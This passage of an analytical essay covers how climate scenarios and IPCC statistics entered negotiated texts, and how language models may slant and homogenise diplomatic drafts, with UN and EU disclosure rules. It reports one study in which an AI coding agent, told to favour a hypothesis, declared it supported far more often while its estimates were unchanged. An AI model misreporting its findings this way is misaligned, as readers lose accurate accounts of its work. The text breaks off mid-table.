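The IPCC's scenarios from 2000 described possible societies without any climate policy, such as a world that industrialises quickly. In 2006 the panel decided to leave the next set to the modelling community so that it would not be assessing its own work. Under the new method, modellers would start with a level of extra heat trapped by greenhouse gases in 2100, measured in watts per square metre, and work out how the world might reach it.

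*The politics of anticipation* (Beck and Mahony, 2018) describes the dispute over the lowest end point. At a 2007 meeting, experts had to choose between 2.9 and 2.6 watts per square metre. Only one modelling group had produced a 2.6 pathway, and it doubted whether the pathway was technically feasible. The climate researchers Malte Meinshausen, Bill Hare and others replied that leaving it out would itself prescribe policy, because it would exclude that future from study and political debate.

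A committee then checked the pathway's logic and calculations, and other groups tried to reproduce it. All four replications reached 2.6 watts per square metre, and all depended on BECCS. The pathway joined the official set as RCP2.6. Beck and Mahony point out that these tests assessed technical soundness and reproducibility, whereas the older scenarios had to be socially plausible. A pathway can therefore pass the newer tests even if it relies on a technology that no electorate has considered.

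The paper argues more broadly that official pathways have a "world-making" power. A speculative calculation gains authority when the IPCC adopts it. Governments can then cite it as evidence that a goal is achievable, and if they adopt the goal, the pathway's technologies seem necessary. Companies and ministries then plan for them, which makes the imagined future more likely. On this account, RCP2.6 helped keep the 2°C limit credible before the 2015 Paris Agreement and brought BECCS into political debate afterwards.

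The first half of this account is well supported, but the second half, on Paris, rests on a reading of published research rather than on negotiating records or interviews with delegates. Political interest also partly preceded RCP2.6, because the European Union was already asking modellers about very low emissions. Including RCP2.6 gave governments a more ambitious goal to consider, even though it tied that goal to one technology. The 2.9 pathway would have needed less BECCS but allowed more warming.

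### Treating the cheapest plan as the right one

A model that minimises cost normally returns one plan for each set of assumptions. Suppose a plan that relies on carbon removal costs 100, and a plan that relies on using less energy costs 103. The model returns only the first. If removal makes up 20 of the 100 and turns out to be a fifth more expensive than expected, the first plan costs 104, more than the second. A reader who saw only the first plan would not know that the two costs were so close.

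Workman, Darch and colleagues (2021), in *Climate policy decision making in contexts of deep uncertainty*, call it a fundamental error to assume that complicated models can define the optimal strategy for climate policy. Many such models assume that a planner or a market knows the future and allocates resources perfectly. They favour technologies whose costs modellers can quantify, and they hide the value judgements behind the target and the measure of cost. Workman and colleagues argue that this has crowded out discussion of alternatives and polarised the debate about carbon removal.

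Workman and colleagues object to treating models, which are tools for exploring possible futures, as guides to the best one. They do not reject models or carbon removal, and they accept that the 1.5°C goal now requires both deep emissions cuts and removal. Other modellers have searched for plans that differ as much as possible while costing nearly the same. Workman and colleagues consider this useful but insufficient, because cost estimates decades ahead are unreliable.

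Pielke's essay makes an older and broader complaint about the "policy envelope", his term for the range of policies and conditions within which an approach can work. The UN's existing approach was to negotiate emissions cuts step by step, and Pielke argues that modellers protected it by adjusting their assumptions about the future until it appeared to succeed. In 2005 the IPCC described BECCS as a new concept that had received little analysis. By 2013 nearly all the IPCC's 2°C scenarios depended on removing CO₂, and according to Pielke no government had debated the technology's merits.

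A decade earlier, he and two colleagues had criticised another assumption, about how fast CO₂ emissions per dollar of output would fall without climate policy. This ratio tends to fall over time even without such policy. Keeping warming below 2°C would require it to fall by 6.4 per cent a year, but it fell by only 1.4 per cent a year between 2000 and 2016, which leaves a gap of 5 percentage points for new policy to close. If a modeller assumes that the ratio will fall by 3.4 per cent a year without policy, the gap shrinks to 3 points and the same policies look much more adequate.

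The arithmetic is sound, and Pielke concedes that the optimistic assumptions may prove right. His claim that scenarios protected a failing approach is harder to test, because governments had their own reasons to prefer gradual cuts and would probably have preferred them even without the models.

### The modellers' replies

Modellers can fairly say that governments asked for these pathways. The Paris conference invited the IPCC to report on 1.5°C, and the panel accepted even though very few scenarios at the time showed the goal as achievable. Modellers then pushed their models until they produced scenarios that met it. The request explains why they studied such a strict limit, but not why they used a 5 per cent discount rate or included so few removal methods.

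IPCC authors also argued that the panel's mandate limited what they could write. Hansson and colleagues read all 717 review comments that mentioned BECCS in three draft chapters of the 1.5°C report, and the authors' responses. Many reviewers thought the draft made BECCS look viable on a huge scale. The IPCC authors agreed to many changes, such as stating that BECCS was unproven at scale and that some pathways did without it. But they declined one request to sharpen the wording on its limits, because this "would be perceived as policy prescriptive and judgmental". The principle of neutrality behind this refusal had also helped to bring a BECCS pathway into the set in 2007.

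Another reply is that scenarios are not forecasts. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) explains that the developers of the newest set, which will inform the next IPCC assessment, assign no probabilities to them. Scenarios and forecasts are indeed different, but readers often miss the distinction. Thousands of papers used an earlier high-emissions scenario, RCP8.5, and some described it as "business as usual" although it was meant as an extreme. The new set's highest scenario leads to 3.3°C of warming by 2100, compared with 4.9°C for RCP8.5 in Hausfather's calculation.

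The scenarios have also changed in response to new evidence and criticism. *Energy and socioeconomic system transformation through a decade of IPCC-assessed scenarios* finds more electrification, wind and solar power in recent pathways that limit warming to 1.5–2°C. In 2018 Arnulf Grubler and colleagues published a scenario that meets the 1.5°C limit through low energy demand, without carbon removal technologies such as BECCS. The newest set includes a "very low" scenario whose developers tried to minimise carbon removal.

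| Newest scenarios with deep cuts | Warming in 2100 (°C) | CO₂ removed 2024–2150 (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 1.6 | 655 |
| Low to negative | 1.7 | 2,360 |
| Low | 1.8 | 1,360 |
| Medium to low | 2.3 | 1,450 |
| High to low | 2.8 | 1,480 |

The first two scenarios end the century at almost the same temperature, but the first needs less than a third as much removal because it cuts emissions sooner. The temperature goal alone therefore doesn't determine how much removal a plan needs. The low-to-negative scenario would put about 1,750 billion tonnes of CO₂ underground, more than the prudent limit of 1,460 billion tonnes estimated in one recent study.

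Even the very low scenario requires removing 655 billion tonnes of CO₂. The developers judge that some overshoot of 1.5°C is now unavoidable, and bringing the temperature back down means taking CO₂ out of the air. Because emissions cuts were delayed, some of the removal that was once a modelling choice is now physically necessary. *The Carbon Removal Obligation* (Bednar, 2025) notes that removal and overshoot allowed each IPCC cycle to show more ambitious scenarios while emissions kept growing.

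### Whose scenarios count

The IPCC summarises hundreds of scenarios with medians and ranges. Modelling teams submit their scenarios voluntarily, so a team that submits more has more influence on the median. Suppose one team submits five scenarios, each with a 40 per cent emissions cut by 2030, and four other teams submit one each, with cuts of 50, 52, 54 and 56 per cent. The median of the nine scenarios is 40 per cent. With one scenario per team, it is 52 per cent.

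CICERO's *Uneven representation of scenarios in IPCC report can lead to biased recommendations* describes how Ida Sognnæs and Glen Peters, researchers at the Norwegian institute, looked for this effect in the IPCC's most recent full assessment. More than 50 models contributed, but four supplied two-thirds of the scenarios, and about half of the scenarios came from a single study. REMIND, a German model whose scenarios tend to cut emissions relatively slowly at first, produced 42 per cent of those that limit warming to 1.5°C.

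| Median in 1.5°C scenarios | All models | Without REMIND |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in greenhouse gases by 2030, from 2019 | 43% | 50% |
| Cut in CO₂ by 2030, from 2019 | 48% | 56% |
| Cut in coal by 2050 | 95% | 83% |
| Cut in gas by 2050 | 43% | 29% |

Removing REMIND shows how sensitive the medians are but doesn't produce a truer figure, since REMIND might be right about the early cuts.

*A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles* (Beath, Smith and colleagues, 2026) keeps every 1.5°C scenario but gives less weight to those that closely resemble others. Each scenario's weight is its relevance multiplied by its quality, divided by a measure of how many near-duplicates it has. The weighting moved the median net-zero year for greenhouse gas emissions from 2098 to 2088 but barely changed the one for CO₂ alone.

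The reweighting also raised the median amount of carbon capture in 2070 by 13 per cent, so greater diversity among the existing scenarios doesn't necessarily reduce the role of capture technology. Beath and colleagues stress that reweighting can't fill gaps in what modellers have studied, and warn that parties could choose weights to suit the story they prefer.

Scenarios are more likely to have gaps when the modellers have similar backgrounds. Gusheva (2024) finds that a small number of men working in Western Europe and the United States dominate the field, although the field's influence on the IPCC fell in the latest assessment. At a workshop in Bangkok, 94 experts from 47 countries discussed, among other things, how to widen the range of people who build scenarios (IPCC, 2023). Governments nominated participants, so they had some say in how the next set of scenarios would develop.

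### From scenario to negotiated wording

The 43 per cent figure is the clearest case of a scenario statistic reaching an agreed text. It was the median of the submitted 1.5°C scenarios, and the IPCC included it in its 2022 summary. According to CICERO, states then used it in the Sharm el-Sheikh Implementation Plan, adopted at that year's UN climate conference. Without the REMIND scenarios in the database, the same method would have given 50 per cent, which would have required world emissions in 2030 to be about 12 per cent lower than under the published figure.

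Nobody knows whether delegates would have accepted 50 per cent, or whether the higher number would have changed any country's policy. The link between BECCS and agreed wording is less direct, because the Paris Agreement doesn't mention the technology.

| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Governments' requests led modellers to produce stricter pathways | The Paris invitation to the IPCC; the EU's questions to modellers | Documented |
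| The mix of models changed the IPCC's headline figures | Recalculation without REMIND | Documented and measured |
| An IPCC figure entered a negotiated text | The 43 per cent in the Sharm el-Sheikh plan | Documented |
| RCP2.6 helped states agree on the Paris temperature goal | Beck and Mahony's reading of published research | Inferred |
| Missing scenarios kept other strategies out of the talks | Critics' arguments about what the models omit | Inferred |
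| Expected removal led governments to cut less now | Substitution inside the models | Inferred |

The last link, that governments may cut emissions less because they expect carbon removal later, matters most for the climate. Grant (2021) reports that in low-carbon scenarios removal often replaces emission cuts, both in the near term and later in the century. Those scenarios come from models that minimise cost, and governments may behave differently. Hansson and colleagues, who share the concern, write that this moral hazard is "not empirically verified". A national plan that weakened a near-term target and gave expected removal as the reason would be stronger evidence.

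## How language models slant and standardise first drafts

When many delegations use language models to write first drafts, the drafts may favour some states' positions and may also become more alike. Either effect can occur without the other. Suppose ten governments want companies to pay different shares of their profits into a fund, from 0 to 10 per cent, with an average of 5. If their drafts range from 0 to 5 per cent and average 2, they are slanted but still varied. If the figure is 5 per cent in all ten drafts, there is no slant, but negotiators have only one number to discuss.

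### A chatbot for the high seas treaty

In June 2023, after almost two decades of talks, states adopted the BBNJ Agreement, a treaty on biodiversity in the high seas. One of the main controversies was how to share the benefits from marine genetic resources, the genetic material of sea life that companies can use in products. In *AI Language Models Could Both Help and Harm Equity in Marine Policymaking*, Ziegler, Lothian and others (2024) describe a chatbot they built to answer questions about the treaty. According to the University of Rhode Island's *Leveraging Technological Equity*, colleagues who worked with negotiators had asked the team whether ChatGPT was safe to use. Some of the team had already seen delegates at the UN use it to draft statements and submissions.

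The bot searches documents from the last session of the talks, including the final text, earlier drafts, delegations' proposals and news reports. It sends the best-matching passages, up to about 2,250 words, to GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT at the time. Hidden instructions tell the model to act as a helpful policy analyst.

The team published twelve examples of the bot's behaviour. The bot did well when the answer was a specific detail in the documents, such as the steps in an environmental impact assessment. It also made plain mistakes. When the team asked how the treaty defines "cumulative impacts", the bot gave two rival definitions from an earlier draft. In another answer, it left out that a committee would have 15 members, although the number was in the passages it had retrieved.

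Other answers made the treaty look more generous to developing countries than it is.

| Question | Bot's answer | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Are marine genetic resources the common heritage of mankind? | Yes | The treaty doesn't go that far |
| Is equity a foundational concept? | Yes, the preamble mentions it | The word appears once, in Article 7 |
| Has the treaty prioritised access and benefit-sharing? | Yes | Most negotiators from developing countries would disagree |
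| The same, "from the perspective of developing countries" | Yes, particularly for them | It leaves out their complaints |

Ziegler and colleagues see this as a bias towards the mainly Western centres of economic power, and they name three sources. First, the underlying model probably learned more from text written in rich countries, which produce the most online content. Second, the negotiation documents under-represent developing countries, whose governments have fewer people to write papers and whose positions don't always appear in English. Diplomats also soften their complaints in these documents. A record of "robust exchanges" may mean that delegations disagreed, but the bot tended to take such phrases literally. The third source is the design of the application, since its hidden instructions and the user's wording can both change the answer.

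This is a useful account of how slant could arise, but it can't establish how often it does. The team was looking for this bias, chose the examples, and calls its explanations somewhat speculative. It reports that the problems persisted with GPT-4. Today's models would probably make fewer of the factual mistakes, but no model can find a complaint that nobody wrote down.

According to CSIRO's *Study finds that AI chatbots neglect diverse sources of conservation expertise*, researchers at the Australian science agency asked ChatGPT 30 questions about ecological restoration, 1,000 times each. Evidence from low- and lower-middle-income countries made up 7 per cent of the answers, although developing countries have made most of the official restoration pledges. Trees accounted for almost 92 per cent of the plants mentioned, while grasslands, savannahs and drylands hardly appeared. A delegate who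 used such answers to draft a restoration target could easily end up with a target for planting trees, which can damage land that was never forest.

### How models vote on General Assembly resolutions

*Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* measured slant on a much larger scale. It gave four models the full texts of 5,555 General Assembly resolutions on which states had split. The prompt told each model to judge the substance without assuming that it represented any country, and to answer only "support", "abstain" or "oppose".

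The simplest way to compare a model's votes with a state's is to score each pair of votes and take the average. Identical votes score 1, a vote for or against paired with an abstention scores 0.75, and opposite votes score 0. GPT-5's closest match was Timor-Leste, at 0.98. This score is misleading because GPT-5 supported nearly everything, as do many small states.

The study therefore also estimated each voter's position on a single scale, using a method that political scientists developed for states. For a voter i, a session t and a resolution v, the model is:

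Z = βᵥθᵢₜ + ε

Here θ is the voter's position, β measures how sharply the resolution separates voters along the scale, and ε is random variation. A high or low Z leads to a vote for or against, depending on the resolution, and an intermediate Z leads to an abstention. The estimated positions depend heavily on resolutions that divide the usual opponents and only slightly on those that nearly everyone supports. The scale has a standard deviation of 1, with the United States towards one end.

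| Model | Resolutions supported (%) | Nearest permanent Security Council member, 2001–2025 (distance) | Distance from the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.3 | Russia (0.25) | 2.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.5 | Russia (0.14) | 2.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.8 | Russia (0.18) | 2.01 |
| DeepSeek | 37.8 | France (0.41) | 1.46 |

All four models, including the three made by American companies, were further from the United States than from any other permanent member. The Chinese model, DeepSeek, was closer to France than to China. A ministry therefore can't infer a model's slant from its developer's nationality.

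A model can score close to Russia on this scale for different reasons. Many resolutions combine a goal that few people would reject with provisions that some states oppose. For example, the Assembly adopted a 2024 resolution on rural poverty by 129 votes to 52, with one abstention. All four models supported it, although it contained language on aid, technology transfer and international financial institutions. A delegate who asked one of these models whether a draft was acceptable might get a yes based on the draft's purpose and miss the paragraph that their government would reject.

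A tendency to approve of official UN language could explain both these results and the treaty bot's apparent preference for Western positions, although the two seem to conflict. The bot repeated the tone of documents celebrating the treaty, and three of the four models endorsed most of the resolutions the Assembly had adopted. The test included only adopted resolutions, so it can't show whether these models would support failed drafts just as readily. DeepSeek, which opposed 45 per cent of the resolutions, doesn't fit this explanation.

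### How far the prompt changes the answer

The voting study used one English prompt and asked about each resolution once, so it didn't measure how much wording affects the votes. Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, told four models to act as Assembly delegates in 5,602 votes from 1946 to 2012 and got a different pattern. Gemini was the only one of the four whose votes ran against those of the United States, and GPT's ran against China's. The two studies also used different model versions, years and measures of agreement, so the change in prompt may not explain the different pattern.

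Ziegler and colleagues report that their bot gave "completely opposite answers" to one question asked in two tones. When told that the treaty's environmental assessments were a failure of the UN and asked for their shortcomings, the bot defended them. When asked what criticisms developing countries had, it listed several. But these are different questions, and a careful analyst could deny that the process had failed and still report what its critics thought. Still, a delegate who wants to know the other side's objections will learn more by asking for them directly. A specific question about the Pacific island states' proposals also drew out their demands better than a general one did.

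Bladon and Bent (2026) provide stronger evidence in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*. They asked seven small models which of two countries had acted more justifiably in invented disputes. They tested each model before and after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was roughly neutral towards China before post-training and favoured it at odds of about 18 to 1 afterwards. Six of the seven models shifted in the direction associated with their developer's country or region.

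The language of the prompt mattered for some models. Mistral, a French model, disfavoured France at odds of about 4 to 1 when prompted in English but slightly favoured it when prompted in French. This result is shaky because Mistral rarely gave a usable answer to the English prompts. Prompting in Chinese moved five of the seven models towards China, but that could be due to chance. Still, the UN works in six official languages, so two delegations could make the same request of the same model in different languages and receive drafts with different slants.

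Telling a model to be neutral may not remove its slant. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) found that simple instructions like this did little to reduce models' preference for particular national accounts of historical events.

### How a supplied text influences its editor

A slanted draft would do less harm if the people who edited it removed the slant, but anchoring makes this harder.

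In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 Americans wrote short posts on whether social media is good for society. Some received suggestions from a version of GPT-3 set up to argue one side. People with the favourable assistant were twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of unaided writers. Even among people who disagreed with their assistant, only 30 per cent noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced.

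The effect on the posts was about twice as large among people who finished in under 160 seconds as among those who took four to six minutes. People chose their own pace, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time pressure, but it is a reason for concern when a delegate has only a weekend to comment on a nine-page draft.

*Reactive Writers*, a follow-up study by Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), suggests how this happens. The researchers interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions, and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. Writers often began judging the assistant's suggestions before they had finished forming their own ideas. Topics from the suggestions then appeared in the essays, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted word for word. The writers felt fully in control because they could always edit the result.

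Unlike these volunteers, diplomats usually have instructions. People who disagreed with the assistant in the 2023 experiment accepted fewer of its suggestions, and a delegate with a firm brief on deep-sea patents would probably do the same. Anchoring is more likely to affect paragraphs where the capital has sent no instructions, which for a small mission may be most of the text.

If many people anchor on similar suggestions, their work converges. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write very short stories and offered some of them ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated stories as 8 per cent more novel and 9 per cent more useful when the writers could request up to five ideas. But stories by writers with access to AI ideas were also more alike, by about a tenth of the full range of similarity among unaided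 stories. Each writer gained from the model, so none had a reason to stop using it, even though the group produced less variety.

### Ten delegations and twenty options

A simple calculation shows how much variety a shared model could remove. Ten delegations each propose one of 20 possible options for a clause. If a delegation picks option i with probability pᵢ, the chance that none of the ten picks it is (1 − pᵢ)¹⁰. The expected number of different options on the table is therefore:

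Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)¹⁰]

If every option is equally likely, each pᵢ is 0.05 and the sum is 20 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰), or about 8.0. If all ten delegations instead use a model that puts 80 per cent of its weight equally on three options and spreads the rest evenly over the other 17, the sum falls to about 4.8. Each of the three favoured options has a probability of about 0.267 and will almost certainly appear, so together they contribute about 2.9. Each of the other 17 has a probability of about 0.012, and together they contribute about 1.9.

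| How delegations choose | Expected number of different options |
|---|---|
| Independently, with all 20 options equally likely | 8.0 |
| Independently, with half the weight on three favourites | 6.9 |
| All use one model, with 80% of the weight on three favourites | 4.8 |
| Five use that model and five choose independently, with all options equally likely | 7.1 |
| Five use that model and five use another with three different favourites | 6.4 |

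The second row is probably a fairer baseline than the first, because diplomats have favourites too. They have read the same earlier treaties, and many belong to groups that coordinate positions. Against that baseline, the model causes a drop from 6.9 to 4.8, rather than from 8.0 to 4.8.

The calculation also leaves out what delegations tell the model. If Norway asks for a clause that protects its fishing fleet and Fiji asks for one that pays for patrol boats, they will get different clauses even from the same model. The example fits best when delegations have no clear position and ask for a standard article. Having fewer options can also help, because delegations that start from similar wording have fewer brackets to remove. Losing options matters most when one of the missing ones would have suited everyone better.

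### How alike models' answers are

The 80 per cent in the example is invented, but models can be at least that concentrated on simple questions. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name one example from each of 95 categories and to pick any word freely. "Oak" made up 95 per cent of the trees. One answer made up at least 80 per cent of responses in 28 of the 96 tasks, and the top answer made up 58 per cent in the median task. With 20 options, ten delegations would produce at most 4.8 different proposals on average if the top option had a 58 per cent share, and at most 2.9 if it had an 80 per cent share.

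People also tend to name the same trees, but models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories that Parikh could compare. The pattern held across companies, so delegations that use different models won't necessarily get different answers. When models didn't give the most common answer, they mostly gave the same runner-up. For example, "mustard" made up 91 per cent of the condiment answers that weren't "ketchup".

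Drafting an article is a very different task from naming a tree, and the evidence on longer texts is less clear. In 2025 Jiang and colleagues argued that models were converging on an "Artificial Hivemind", partly because their answers to the same open-ended prompt had very similar vectors. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that the study compared these with answers to unrelated prompts, which are bound to look different. They instead compared answers that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt, and found that between 20 and 32 per cent of pairs passed the original study's threshold for high similarity. Pairs in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much of the measured similarity came from answering the same question.

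A study of treaty drafts would face the same problem, since clauses with opposite effects can use nearly the same words.

### AI agents as independent analysts

On a longer and more technical task, AI systems produced as much variety as people by some measures. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) repeated an exercise in which 73 research teams had used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. They ran two AI agents (systems that carry out a multi-step task on their own) 20 times each and compared the results with those of 20 of the human teams.

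| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical models run, in total | 342 | 1,058 | 359 |
| Typical overlap between two models' design choices | about 0.45 | about 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Share that included Eastern Europe (%) | 25 | 10 | 5 |
| Share that used all available countries (%) | 15 | 10 | 5 |

The overlap between two statistical models is the number of design choices they share divided by the number of distinct choices across both, so a higher figure means less variety. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matched the human teams' diversity and Claude Code exceeded it. The conclusion about Codex is generous, because although it ran about as many models as the human teams did, its models were much more alike.

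Both agents also narrowed the choice of countries. In treaty work, a background paper that leaves out Eastern Europe could miss how a clause would affect a whole negotiating group, and variety in statistical technique wouldn't make up for that.

In the same study, when the researchers told the agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, Claude Code's estimates barely changed, but the share of its reports in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10 to 90 per cent. Codex's share rose only from 15 to 25 per cent, a difference that chance could explain. Telling the agents only that they believed the hypothesis had little effect on either one. A delegation could therefore receive sound numbers under a conclusion that someone had ordered in advance, and a reader of the summary alone would not notice.

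### Can lists, prompts and several models restore variety?

A model can also give a delegation more choices, especially late at night, when its members may be too tired to think of more than three ways to phrase a funding clause. Suppose there are 20 possible phrasings and each of ten delegations thinks of three at random. Together they would think of about 16. If they all rely instead on the same model-written list of ten, each delegation sees more than three times as many phrasings, but the group sees only ten. If each delegation writes down its own three before reading the list, the total rises to about 18.

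The order matters in this example because the delegations' own ideas supply the options the model leaves out. But the writers Bhat and colleagues studied often reacted to suggestions before they had finished thinking.

Asking for several options also seems to help. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, about 80 per cent of the answers compared it to a river. Some models listed several metaphors instead of one, and 26 of the 37 comparisons in the collection appeared only in those lists. A delegate who asks for a single clause may get the most common wording, but asking for ten versions will probably produce some less common ones. The team also found that changing the prompt reliably increased the measured variety of answers.

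*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) gave three models personas with the same backgrounds as a group of human writers. Prompting in the writers' own languages made the models' metaphors more varied, but none of the models' collections was as varied as the human writers'. The study recommends that people produce the ideas, in their native language where possible, and use AI to polish the wording. This approach would suit many delegates who have to negotiate in English, although AI polishing also made the writers' phrasing more alike.

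Using several models restores variety only if they tend to suggest different options. In the ten-delegation example, adding a second model that favours three other options raises the expected number of options from 4.8 to 6.4, but adding one that favours the same three leaves it at 4.8. Support in the General Assembly votes ranged from 38 to 97 per cent, which suggests that models can differ widely on political questions, while Parikh's census suggests that they often agree on routine ones. A delegation could easily check whether two models differ by giving them the same request and comparing the clauses.

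### Effects on real negotiators

None of these studies measured slant or convergence among real negotiators. The writing experiments used online volunteers, and the voting studies had no human participants. Ziegler and colleagues saw delegates using ChatGPT, which shows that delegates use it but not whether it affects their texts. Pérez-Hernández, the diplomat who built simulated embassies, offers a practitioner's judgement without measurements, warning that similar tools could narrow the range of views in a negotiation but also expecting three diplomats with well-configured agents to do work that once needed fifteen.

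Real talks could turn out better or worse than the experiments suggest. Unlike the volunteers, delegations have opponents with a strong interest in finding a slanted clause. But those opponents may miss it too if they review the text with a model that has the same slant.

Training exercises for diplomats would be a good place to test whether language models slant and standardise first drafts. Organisers could give every team the same mandate, let a randomly chosen half use a language model, and collect all proposals before the teams meet. They could count the different options in each half to measure how similar the drafts are. To measure slant, they could ask experienced negotiators to judge which states each draft favours, without telling them which teams used a model.

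## Disclosure, review and keeping options open

Negotiators can take account of a slanted draft or a doubtful forecast only if they know a model produced it. The UN and the European Commission have rules on how their staff use AI, and the Commission has older rules on the evidence behind its proposals. The published AI rules deal mainly with secrecy and accuracy, much less with telling readers that staff used a model.

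### Rules for UN and Commission staff

The broadest UN rules on AI are the UN Chief Executives Board's *Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). These ten principles, which build on a recommendation by UNESCO, include transparency, human oversight and accountability. Agencies have mostly developed their AI tools separately, and the Board's *Report on the Operational Use of AI in the UN System* (2024) warned that this could lead them to duplicate one another's work.

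The United Nations' *Updated UN Guidance on the Use of AI Tools at Work* (2025) allows Secretariat staff to use one free chatbot for everyday work, but they must keep strictly confidential material out of it. They must also check its output for invented people, dates and research, and they remain accountable for the result. The guidance doesn't tell them to disclose that they used AI, and it doesn't cover diplomats, who work for their own governments.

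UN rules for pictures are more detailed than those for text. The UN Department of Peace Operations' *The Use of AI Generated Audiovisual Content* (2026) sets a procedure for peacekeeping staff but largely leaves out the drafting and editing of written documents.

The European Commission came closer to a rule on drafting in its *Guidelines for Staff on the Use of Online Available Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Its information management board adopted the guidelines on 27 April 2023, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission issues internal guidelines on using generative AI models*. Staff may not share non-public information with an online chatbot, or rely on one for critical and time-sensitive work. They must also "never directly replicate" a chatbot's output in public documents, especially legally binding ones.

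This last rule is strict but narrow. An official who rewords a generated article has arguably not replicated it directly. The guidelines also cover only outside tools that anyone can use online, and leave the Commission's own tools to case-by-case assessment. The 2023 ban therefore does not cover GPT@EC, the in-house tool staff can use to draft text.

The Commission has since revised the guidelines. Le Borgne had to file a formal request in November 2025 to see the July 2025 version (*I would like access to Guidelines for staff*). The Commission extended its deadline by 15 working days, then released its guide for staff and nine related documents.

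In 2024 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission about three AI tools it was planning, including one to analyse public feedback (European Ombudsman, 2024). A feedback tool could affect a proposal before anyone drafts it, by leaving an unusual suggestion out of a summary. According to the International Ombudsman Institute's *European Ombudsman makes suggestions to help ensure accountability*, the Ombudsman wanted every system that supports Commission decisions to be accurate, to let officials give reasons and to stay under effective human oversight, because many requirements of the EU's AI Act apply only to high-risk systems.

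The Commission's Better Regulation rules set stricter requirements for numbers than its AI guidelines set for text. They require officials to consult the public and to compare the effects of several policy options in an impact assessment. The Commission's research service runs MIDAS, a public inventory of the models used in these assessments. Each entry describes what a model does and who owns it, which helps readers ask better questions, but does not include the data. For example, MIDAS lists PRIMES, the energy model whose figures the acid rain negotiators could not see in 2025.

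### Two complaints against the Commission

In November 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman that the Commission had used generative AI in public documents. RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT* reports that the group had found at least one ChatGPT-generated link in the Commission's reply to a request for documents. The group wanted the Commission to disclose any use of AI in a public document and name the tool, even if staff had checked the output. The Commission replied that it had its own GPT tool and that "there is always human oversight".

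The evidence was weak, because an official could have used ChatGPT to find a source and then written the text alone. But the Commission answered a complaint about disclosure by talking about checking. It could have added one line to the document to tell readers what the tool had done.

The complaint does not appear to have led to a public finding. In spring 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, had three open inquiries on AI, according to *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* in The Brussels Times. They concerned technical standards, experts who use AI to assess funding bids, and possible gaps between the AI Act and its code of practice.

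The other case shows how institutions set aside review duties under time pressure, although it was not about AI. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission’s compliance with ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2025) examined three sets of proposals that the Commission had treated as urgent and prepared without an impact assessment.

| Proposal | Commission's reason for urgency | Another problem |
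|---|---|---|
| Lighter sustainability rules for companies | Competitiveness | Departments had less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment |
| Measures against migrant smuggling | Europol's operational needs | One of the two proposals gave no reason for the missing assessment |
| Looser environmental rules for farmers | Protests across member states | The supporting evidence came out after the law |

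The Commission argued that its rules were flexible tools, not binding law, that they allowed exemptions in urgent cases, and that it had collected the relevant evidence. A government can't always wait for a full study, but officials also use impact assessments to compare alternatives. In the smuggling case, the Commission justified skipping the assessment partly by claiming that it had little or no choice of policy. The complainants believed it had several options, and readers had no official comparison to help them decide who was right.

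The Ombudsman found that the shortcomings together amounted to maladministration. The Commission then agreed to record and explain future exemptions, according to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026). In April 2026 the Commission also listed four factors for judging urgency, including a "political context creating a need for urgent action", which could fit almost any proposal. The Ombudsman closed the cases that June, although she still found the Commission's plans unclear. She will return to the subject once the Commission has revised its rules.

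The Commission also repeated its promise to publish a shorter analytical document within three months of an urgent proposal. The farming law passed 59 days after the Commission proposed it, so a document that met this deadline could still have arrived a month after the vote.

A duty to disclose AI use would come under the same pressure in a negotiation with a weekend deadline. A chair could reduce the risk by refusing to circulate a text without its model record. The chair could also publish who asked for any exemption, on what grounds, and who agreed to it. The Ombudsman wants the Commission to record the same details.

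### A model record for one clause

A model record is a published note of which model someone used on a text, for what purpose, with what inputs, and what they did with the output. A partial precedent is the data-protection record that the European Ombudsman publishes for the GPT@EC pilot, which covers the system, its provider, and the tasks staff may and may not give it. That record describes the tool in general, but negotiators need to know what the tool contributed to a particular clause.

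The invented record below accompanies this article in a zero draft: "By 2032, each Party shall ensure that its main ports can receive at least 80 per cent of the waste from visiting ships."

| Field | What the drafter enters | Entry for the ports clause |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Every model, with the date of use | A commercial language model, version 4.1, 3 March 2027; a port waste model, version 2.0, 1 March 2027 |
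| Task | The request itself, in its original language | "Write five versions of an article on port waste facilities, using the attached forecast" (English) |
| Sources | Documents and data that the model received or retrieved | Two earlier treaties; a survey of 60 ports, 45 of them in rich countries |
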